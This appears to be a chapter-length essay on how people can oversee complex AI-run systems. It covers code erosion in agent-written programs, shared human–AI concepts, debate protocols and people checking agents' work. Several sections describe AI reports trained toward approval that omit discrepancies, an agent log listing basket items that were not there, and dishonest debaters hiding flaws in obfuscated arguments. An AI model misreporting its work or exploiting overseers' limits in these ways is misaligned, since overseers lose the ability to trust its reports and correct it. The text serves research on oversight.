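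A circuit breaker stops activity when some measure passes a limit. After the flash crash, American exchanges tried pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that had moved 10% within five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*). AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, a program that spreads traffic across servers, could remove. Such rules interrupt useful work, sometimes because of a false alarm. They limit harm without explaining its cause, and five minutes is very little time to understand a failure that took investigators months to explain. They also require that stopping be safe, so they suit share trading but not an aircraft in flight.

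Engineers can also restrict which parts may interact. If 100 agents can all contact each other, there are 4,950 possible links. If they are split into ten groups of ten, and one member of each group handles outside messages, there are 495. The chart of the system then matches its actual channels, which makes the system easier to understand. But a message between ordinary members of different groups takes three steps instead of one, and a group is cut off if its messenger fails.

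The depositors in the simulation could not communicate, but they affected each other through the bank's finances, so blocking messages would not have saved the bank. Fu and colleagues cut failures from 77% to 26% by letting depositors form coalitions that bound their members to keep money in the bank. Members had to give notice before they could leave, even if they had a good reason to withdraw at once.

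Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of underlying models so that agents are less likely to fail together. This can mean using some weaker models. Choosing models from different companies may also add less variety than a buyer expects, since Ross and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity between models from the same company and models from different ones. Variety limits harm but makes the system harder to understand, because people have more kinds of agent to learn about.

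Simulation lets people test the whole system before they rely on it. If each test took one minute, a computer could try every pair of faults among 100 modules in under four days and every group of three in 16 weeks. With 100 computers, the groups of three would take little more than a day. The number of combinations is a smaller obstacle for machines than for people. But faults can also happen in different orders and at different times, as at AWS, and testing these variations multiplies the number of tests. Hammond and colleagues point out that simulating large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much, while a cheaper simulation may not behave like the real system. A good simulation can help people predict a failure, but they may still be unable to explain it.

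For some designs, software can explore every sequence of events in a simplified model. Amazon engineers reported in 2015 that this method had found a flaw in DynamoDB that took at least 35 steps to appear. Reviews and ordinary tests had missed it.

Engineers can use a proof instead of listing the sequences. They write a contract for each part that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others, then prove that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions. At AWS, the delayed Enactor relied on the assumption that no other Enactor would put a newer plan into effect between its check and its change. The other Enactors did not guarantee this, so an attempted proof would have exposed the gap if someone had written the assumption down. One remedy is to make the check and the change a single step that no other Enactor can interrupt, but the others then have to wait, which slows updates.

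The reasoning also needs a starting point. If every depositor promises to stay as long as the others do, the promises hold whether everyone stays or everyone leaves. A sound version would begin with everyone's money in the bank and have each depositor promise to stay for another round if nobody left in the last one.

Such a proof partly makes up for people's inability to follow the interactions, because they can rely on a short statement about the whole system. Proofs like this are harder to get for AI agents, since nobody can yet prove that a language model will behave as promised. The software around the agents can sometimes enforce the promised behavior. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, the program itself blocked withdrawals by depositors whose commitments were still in force. An overseer could use that block in a proof without understanding the agents, but the proof would cover only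 withdrawals, not anything else the agents did to protect themselves.

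## When the AI decides where the boundaries go

A contract between two parts of a system is useful only if nothing important passes between them outside it. Human engineers try to ensure this when they divide up a system, partly so that other people can follow the design. An optimiser, a program that searches for whatever scores best, will do the same only if doing so improves the score.

### A circuit that nobody designed

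In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one, using a block of 100 cells. Thompson's program started with random wirings, tested each one on the real chip, bred new ones from the best, and repeated this for several thousand generations.

The final circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, without the clock that engineers normally use to synchronise a digital circuit. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at fixed values and checked whether the circuit still worked. About two-thirds of the cells made no difference. But a few mattered even though no path of wires led from them to the output. They must have affected the other cells in some way that the wiring diagram didn't show, perhaps through the shared power supply or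 electrical interference between neighbouring cells.

An engineer reading the diagram would have deleted those cells as useless. Wiring diagrams are normally reliable because engineers stick to designs in which only the wires matter, even when this makes the circuits larger or slower. Thompson's program wasn't limited to such designs. The circuit it produced worked properly only over a temperature range of about 10 degrees Celsius, and it worked less well in another part of the same chip.

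This was one small circuit from a search that rewarded only performance. It shows that an optimiser can ignore the boundaries people rely on, but not how often that will happen. AI coding agents start much closer to human practice, because they learned from code that people wrote and work in languages with functions and modules.

### What coding agents do when left to organise their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch, given a description of what it should do. At each later checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and has to extend its own code, with no memory of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The descriptions cover only what a user of the program can observe, so the agent alone decides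 how to organise the code.

One problem asks for a code search tool that at first has to handle only Python files. The second checkpoint adds two more languages, the third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite later.

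Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, which is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few complicated functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its complexity is the number of independent routes through it, or roughly one more than the number of decisions it contains. The measure has two steps:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

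erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 16, and erosion is zero. An agent then puts every new feature into one of them, until that function is 100 lines long with a complexity of 40. Its mass is now 400, the other nine still have a combined mass of 144, and erosion is 0.74. If the agent had put the new features into separate functions of complexity 4, erosion would still be zero.

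In one program written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the main function similarly grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects maintained by people, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human projects |
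|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Average share of redundant or duplicated lines | 44% | 19% |

The agents' code was therefore twice as eroded. The comparison of speeds is rougher, because each step an agent takes adds a batch of new features, while a step in a human project may be a small repair. The human projects are also ones that somebody thought worth maintaining.

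The agents often got the behaviour wrong as well. None solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Tests from earlier checkpoints carry over, so a single early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint.

Better instructions helped at first. Orlanski and colleagues told three of the models to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and other common faults, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the code usually still got worse as requirements accumulated. Only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it started with.

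Newer models still have the problem. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard with later results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of checkpoints at a very high effort setting, with an erosion of 0.56. At a medium setting it passed 14.8%, with an erosion of 0.70, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Agents can do much better when the structure is the task. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) asks them to rethink and rewrite the collaboration code in a document app, after repeated crashes left users unable to open their work. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. No other listed model scored above 63. The benchmark covers only one codebase, but the result suggests that the best agents can produce good structure when asked. The basic prompt in SlopCodeBench, by contrast, told agents that they only needed to meet the specification.

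### What erosion leaves out

Nobody in the SlopCodeBench study had to explain the agents' code, predict what it would do or repair it. Erosion measures where the decisions in a program are, which is only loosely related to whether a person can understand them.

Opus 4.7's 240-line function illustrates the difference. Much of its growth came from repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options. This raises the complexity score, but a reader who has understood one pair has nearly understood them all. Conversely, a program of hundreds of tiny functions that call each other in a tangle could have an erosion of zero and still be very hard to read.

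The human projects are also a reason for caution. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, has an erosion of 0.41, almost twice that of the web framework Flask, but people have maintained both for years. On average, projects with more than 10,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, are slightly more eroded than hobby projects.

Erosion hardly mattered to the agents' success either, since its correlation with a program's chance of passing the next checkpoint was −0.02. Eroded programs cost somewhat more to extend, with a correlation of 0.17, but a program's length predicted cost much better. Badly organised code may therefore do little to hinder the agent that wrote it, even if it greatly hinders a person who later has to read it. Researchers could measure the effect on people by giving programmers an agent's program and a human-written one that does the same job, then asking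 what a particular change would break in each.

### Whether machines will arrive at human concepts

People might not need to demand readable structure if AI systems naturally divided the world up as people do. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers translating between human and machine concepts the central problem in getting AI to do what people want. A system that could predict the world molecule by molecule would not need the idea of a tree, so somebody would have to connect the word "tree" to whatever the system represents instead.

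If people ask the AI to make the connection, the same problem arises with the request, which the AI first has to understand. Wentworth compares this to asking a Korean speaker for help with translation by using an English–Korean dictionary that is 95% accurate. The request may seem to work until a rare misunderstanding matters. One reply is to start with slow, reversible tasks and correct errors as they appear. This should deal with common errors, but people will meet few of the rare ones during such a trial.

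Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that would survive translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be a person and an AI. Each explains what they observe using hidden variables, called latents, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to pick out two parts of the world, and they make the same predictions about them.
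- Alice's latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that someone who knows it can learn nothing more about one part by studying the other. Bob's latent does the same.
- Either part alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's latent.

If these conditions hold, Alice's latent is a *natural latent*, and anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, no matter how much their models differ.

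Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled down in a closed container, two well-separated regions share a temperature, which Alice can find by measuring either one. Once she knows it, she can learn practically nothing about the positions of the molecules in one region from the exact positions of those in the other. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two regions share, so it must contain the temperature in some form, even if Bob has never heard of temperature.

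Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob could choose a complete record of either region as his latent, since it contains everything that region shares with the other. A concept that Alice can recover from any latent Bob might pick must therefore be recoverable from each region alone.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always agree. Given one batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the other batch's answer is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a single fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the answer by at most about 0.12 bits.

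Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents where part of a system's state barely changes over some period while the rest gets scrambled. Simon's two well-insulated rooms, a near-decomposable system, behave this way. Each room's average temperature changes slowly, while differences within the room disappear. Systems that people can safely summarise may therefore also be those in which a person and an AI would settle on similar summaries.

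This is a good reason to expect some shared concepts, but the conditions are demanding. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a system may have no natural latent. Many facts that matter to an overseer, such as whether a particular valve is stuck or what an agent has promised one customer, also exist in only one place. Such a fact can't be worked out independently from each of two separate parts of the system, so the theorem gives no assurance about it.

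Requiring both agents to make the same predictions is also awkward, because people often want an AI that predicts better than they do. The theorem still applies to the predictions the two share, but an overseer most needs help with the others.

The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. In work on causal abstraction, researchers who set no such limit could match almost any procedure to almost any neural network. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

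Finally, if Alice is the person, her natural latents are guaranteed to be somewhere in the AI's model. The guarantee doesn't apply in reverse, so the AI's model may also contain much that she has no concept for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its neural network, even though it had never seen a human game. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts. Researchers also found the "carry" variable in Llama, and it turned out to matter little to Llama's addition. But the chess result does suggest that some human ideas about chess reflect the game as well as the people who play it.

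Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and searched its network for patterns that set the two apart. They then applied two filters:

- A pattern had to be teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve at new positions after training on a few examples. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
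- It had to be new, meaning that the researchers could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving patterns. They then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. Nobody told them what the patterns were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

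| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this pattern solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

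These results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe them as only a proof of concept. The study had four participants and no group that practised without AlphaZero's help, so the later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned to look for stranger moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but chose a different move in a similar puzzle after the lesson. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

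The study also provides little evidence about explanation. The grandmasters learned to predict some of AlphaZero's choices, but the researchers struggled to put the patterns into words and warned that their descriptions might not fully capture them. An overseer trained this way could predict a decision without being able to explain it to a court or a colleague.

The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers selected patterns for being teachable and taught them to some of the best players in the world, in a game with fixed rules. We can infer little from the results about the many candidates that failed the filters, or about how a board of directors would cope with a new idea from an AI that runs a supply chain.

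### Boundaries drawn for people

People can set the boundaries themselves and let the AI fill in the parts, instead of hoping that the AI's boundaries will make sense. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) proposes a way to do this for software. A program consists of *concepts*, meaning functions that a user would recognise, such as passwords, comments or upvotes. Each concept has its own data and actions and may not refer to any other concept. All connections between concepts are in separate rules called *synchronizations*, which specify what should happen when certain actions occur under certain conditions.

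Registration on a website needs rules like these:

- When someone asks to register, create a user with the name and email address they gave.
- When that succeeds, store the password they chose.
- When it fails, send back the reason.

Meng and Jackson found a bug in their own version of these rules. If someone signed up with an unacceptable password, the site rejected the password but had already created the user. When the person tried again with a better password, the site refused because the name was taken. The User and Password concepts had each worked correctly, so this was an interaction failure like those among Amazon's Enactors, though much smaller.

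Such a failure often has no obvious place in a hierarchical description, but here it was in the rules. The system records every action and the rule that triggered it, so Meng and Jackson could trace the failed request to the few rules involved. They gave these rules to a language model and described the problem. The model correctly explained the cause and proposed checking the password before creating the user. The repair added two rules and changed one, and the rest of registration continued to work.

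Meng and Jackson's main case study was a blogging site that programmers have built in more than a hundred ways to compare programming tools. They first wrote a version by hand, which passed the standard tests, and then had a language model produce another. The model wrote almost all the concepts successfully on the first attempt, writing each one without seeing the code for the others. The rules took several rounds because tests kept revealing missing ones. One missing rule was that only a comment's author could delete it. The standard tests didn't check for this, and the researchers found the omission with their own tests.

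This example suggests that a person can read every rule in a program and find each one sensible, but still fail to notice that a rule is missing. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), which describes a later version of the approach, explains that a developer can look up all the rules that connect a given set of concepts. That should help someone who already suspects a gap to find it. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) combines a language model with verification, which could expose missing rules if people can state what the rules together must achieve.

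Meng and Jackson acknowledge that the many small rules made it harder to see at a glance everything that happens after a request. They looked at a few conventional versions of the blogging site and found that the code often broke its own rules about which parts could depend on which. They did not compare the approaches systematically or test whether other programmers understood their version better.

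The boundaries also have to hold while the program runs. In the case study, the model couldn't make one concept depend on the internals of another because it wasn't given them. An agent with access to the whole program could create such dependencies, much as Thompson's cells influenced each other by routes other than the wires. Meng and Jackson mention that concepts could run as separate processes, which would make this harder.

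### What readable structure costs, and who pays

Forcing a system to use human boundaries may make it perform worse. Thompson's circuit worked with a few dozen cells and no clock because his program could exploit effects that an engineer would have ruled out. A chess program limited to standard human principles would probably have missed AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, since trading a queen for less valuable pieces goes against those principles.

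SlopCodeBench gives a rough idea of the cost for software. This is how the instructions to write cleaner code affected the three models:

| Model | Erosion | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

For GPT-5.5, this is a drop from 29 checkpoints to 18. But better structure may not be the reason, because the instructions also discouraged extra defensive checks, and a program with fewer checks may handle errors badly. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the instructions than without them.

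Boundaries chosen by humans can also improve performance. Engineers who use a clock and ignore stray electrical effects get circuits that work on any chip of the same type, over a wide range of temperatures. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, argue that clear modules help AI too, because a programmer can give the model just the code it needs for a task. They contrast this with letting agents work freely on messy existing code. Their case study partly supports this argument, since the model wrote most concepts correctly without seeing the rest of the program.

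How much a system loses by being readable probably depends on which parts people insist on being able to read. A company could let an optimiser arrange the inside of a component in any way, as long as the component had a readable interface and passed strict tests. Thompson's circuit would then be a box that receives a tone and outputs whether it is high or low. Few people would need to know how it worked, but someone would have to discover that it failed outside a narrow range of temperatures, which its wiring diagram wouldn't show. If experts can learn even some of an AI's new concepts, as the grandmasters seem to have done, its designers also need not restrict it to concepts people already know.

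Where readable structure still costs more, competition affects who is willing to pay for it. Suppose a firm sells a service for 100 and spends 90 to provide it, including 25 on AI. Readable structure adds 12% to the AI bill, the average increase Orlanski and colleagues found for their two alternative prompts, so the firm's profit falls from 10 to 7. Suppose it also prevents failures that would have cost an average of 5, 2 to the firm and 3 to its customers and the public. On balance, society gains 2 but the firm loses 1, and a rival that skips the expense can charge less.

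The firm may not even notice its share of the benefit, because it pays for structure now and the failure it avoids would have come at some unknown later date. Bad structure might eventually make the firm's own AI work more expensive, but the weak link between erosion and later costs in SlopCodeBench suggests that rising costs would give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues' worry that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind therefore also applies to firms that pay for readable structure.

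If the firm had to compensate everyone harmed by its failures, spending 3 on readable structure would save it 5. But courts would have to establish what went wrong inside systems that may be hard to read. A regulator could instead require readable structure from every firm in the market. Rivals could then no longer undercut the careful firm by leaving it out, though competitors in countries without such a rule could still undercut them all. Customers would probably pay most of the cost through higher prices.

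## When AI systems write the summaries that people oversee by

Somebody has to write the descriptions at every level, and the number of descriptions grows as fast as the system does. In a large AI-run system, AI will have to write nearly all of them. An overseer who can't read the system itself then depends on these summaries, and may not be able to spot their faults by reading them.

Suppose AI agents handle refunds for a large shop, and a director reads a one-page report on them each week. The report can mislead the director in several ways:

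- It can leave out something important. One page can't mention every customer, and the AI had no reason to think that a delay in one town mattered.
- It can repeat an error from below. An agent counted some late refunds as cancelled orders, and every summary above it faithfully passed on the wrong total.
- It can be the kind of report that directors like. Earlier directors gave better ratings to reports that sounded calm and complete, and training made such reports more common.

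Every abstraction leaves things out, and the director can often fill a gap by asking for more detail. Comparing a few figures with customers' bank records can expose an error made at a lower level. These remedies work less well when the AI writing the reports was trained to produce ones that people approve of. If the same AI supplies the extra detail or picks the records to compare, that training has shaped those choices too.

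### How a mild preference becomes a rule

Companies commonly train language models on human approval. People compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The first model then learns to write outputs that the second model scores highly.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a version of this method in which the scores represent the odds that a reader would prefer one output to another. A penalty with weight β discourages the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, then for any two outputs A and B,

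new odds of A over B = old odds × (odds that readers prefer A)<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose two reports on the same week differ only in that one mentions an unexplained discrepancy. Readers who can't see the records prefer the smoother report 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the smoother report by about 58. A model that wrote each version half the time before training would write the smoother one 98% of the time afterward. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.02 for most of their runs, which allows even more drift.

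This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone and without the readers being careless. A report without loose ends is better when there are none to report, but readers also reward it when there are some. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano think that when nobody has a correct answer to compare with, any incentive scheme is likely to reward the answer that sounds plausible to supervisors over the one the model believes is best.

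Researchers can correct for a preference they know about. Raters may favour longer summaries because these contain more, so Wu and colleagues asked them to judge how well each summary used its length. Length then made little difference. But their model developed an unexpected habit of beginning summaries by saying that some character "reflects". To limit such habits, they started each new round of this training from a model that had learned by imitating human-written summaries.

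### Summaries of summaries of novels

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could train an AI on work too long for them to check. They chose novels averaging more than 100,000 words and used GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

The program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book, which usually took four rounds. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from earlier in the story.

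People rated each summary only against the text it directly summarised, which saved a great deal of time. A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks took.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model scored six out of seven on just over 5% of its summaries, a score that human summaries sometimes received. On average its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

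Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step because they contained the errors from every step. If 95% of statements stay accurate in each of four rounds, only 81% are accurate after the fourth. Williamson's formula for a firm's instructions uses the same arithmetic. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. A rater who checked the next level's summary against this one would not have caught the mistake.

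The model also left out important things. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Wu and colleagues were more worried about themes spread thinly through a book, such as a slowly growing resentment. Each sign may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme can disappear even if every summary is sensible. A firm could lose sight of declining staff morale in the same way.

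Layers did help people find some mistakes. Anyone with the full set of summaries could trace the marriage proposal down to the passage about the dance. They could not discover the missing presidency this way, because the top summary didn't mention it. Some additions had no source in the book. When the researchers renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", a name it had learned in its earlier training.

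Telling a model what the reader wants to know may reduce omissions. In one small experiment, researchers reran the whole summarization process for each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, telling the model at every step to look for the answer. The final texts correctly answered 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But an overseer can't always know in advance what to ask, and rerunning the process for every question takes a lot of computation.

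Current models can read a whole novel at once and would avoid many of these mistakes. But OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is probably too many for one model to read together, so somebody would again have to divide them up.

### Judges who each see one step

Other researchers tested, without using AI, whether people could solve or judge a hard problem by each handling a small part. If they could, then AI could perhaps do the parts, and a person could check any one of them.

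*solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from late 2018 in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone new to the problem. Groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading. The same player made good progress when someone had already identified a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser thought the experiment supported few overall conclusions, since the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulties.

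Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested judgement instead. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by one or two quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to be true, and the claim passed only if every step did.

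Without any argument, judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the pass mark that worked best, 10 of 24 true claims passed and only 1 of 25 false ones did. But Ought chose that pass mark after seeing the results. With a more ordinary rule, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. Its subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see it spread. Both were reasonable, but he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing.

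Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections and breaking the arguments into smaller steps. Critics' explanations would probably have exposed the false claim in this example. Smaller steps might not have, because the claim depended on how the subclaims fitted together. The missing rule in Meng and Jackson's blogging site was similarly hard to notice because each existing rule looked sensible.

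### People checking agents in 2026

Newer studies have people use working AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent. The agent's display is already layered, with a plan at the top, a summary of each stage below it, and then individual actions linked to screenshots.

In the first of the three studies, 12 employees of a technology company each ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordered pizza and side dishes. The agent's log showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the log could differ from what had happened.

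The researchers then tried three other ways of presenting finished work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary:

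| Result with the new display | Change |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 0.65 lower |
| Accuracy | 0.18 higher, which they did not consider meaningful |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 higher |

Each study had only 12 participants, so the effect sizes are rough. Still, the last row suggests a risk in how companies choose displays. If a design team chose a display by asking customers which one they preferred, or how sure they felt, that would be another case of selection for approval. The team could end up with a display that made customers more confident without making them more accurate.

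In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others misread the evidence they had. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said they seldom looked closely at an agent's work until something broke.

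Human checking may still be worthwhile despite these results. According to *READY or Not* (2026), a meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But an average can hide rare disasters, and an overseer might accept slightly worse average results to prevent one. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments also use artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

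Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people also need to know what an agent looked for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened. *Atlas* (2026) describes a display that could help by showing an agent's research as a branching path. The path includes directions the agent ruled out or put off, and a reader can open any of these to see why. In 28 runs of about 84 minutes each, agents put off an average of 22 options and ruled out six. A report of findings alone could omit all of them. But the agent writes the reasons itself, so a reader who sees that it rejected an option still may not know the real reason.

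### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A second AI could help by looking for mistakes in the first one's work. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and narrow their disagreement to something a person can judge. The person then decides which answer is right.

For example, one AI writes a long change to a program, and another says that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step. The second objects that one step relies on an out-of-date manual. The person then only needs to check which version of a code library the company uses. The person follows a single path down a hierarchy, and the second AI chooses which part to examine at each level.

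Debate works if the honest debater knows which step of an argument to challenge. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people about physics problems and found that the honest debater often did not know. A dishonest debater could make an argument in which every step looked sound. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

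Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which nobody has done. The dishonest debater can then divide each range again, repeatedly.

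Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 50 steps at random finds the flaw only 5% of the time. An obfuscated argument looks nearly the same to the judge as an honest one, where every step passes, because almost all of its steps pass too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They couldn't find a similar way to recognise the dishonest arguments about physics. Honest arguments were also long and delicate. In two of them, less than half of the argument already had around 30 parts, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to reach the right verdict.

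They concluded that people can trust an argument reached this way only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They thought many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may know the answer from experience that no chain of simple steps can reproduce.

### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a change to the rules. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find a flaw. They proceed as follows:

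1. The prover splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gets a small reward at the start if the estimator rates the prover's answer as probably right. After that, the prover earns rewards by correctly identifying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and the reward is larger when the estimator's error is larger.

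Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can call the whole claim false and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover challenges a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01 at most. A prover that can't find its own flaw therefore gets very little reward.

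Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low reward without needing vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also earn a reliable reward, but only if it can answer every subclaim it uses and if its argument is *stable*. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole:

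chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong answer, and ρ measures how sensitive the claim is to errors in the subclaims. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug report that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of changing. If instead the claim depends on ten steps all being right, ρ is 10, and a 5% chance of error in each step could give the claim a 50% chance of changing.

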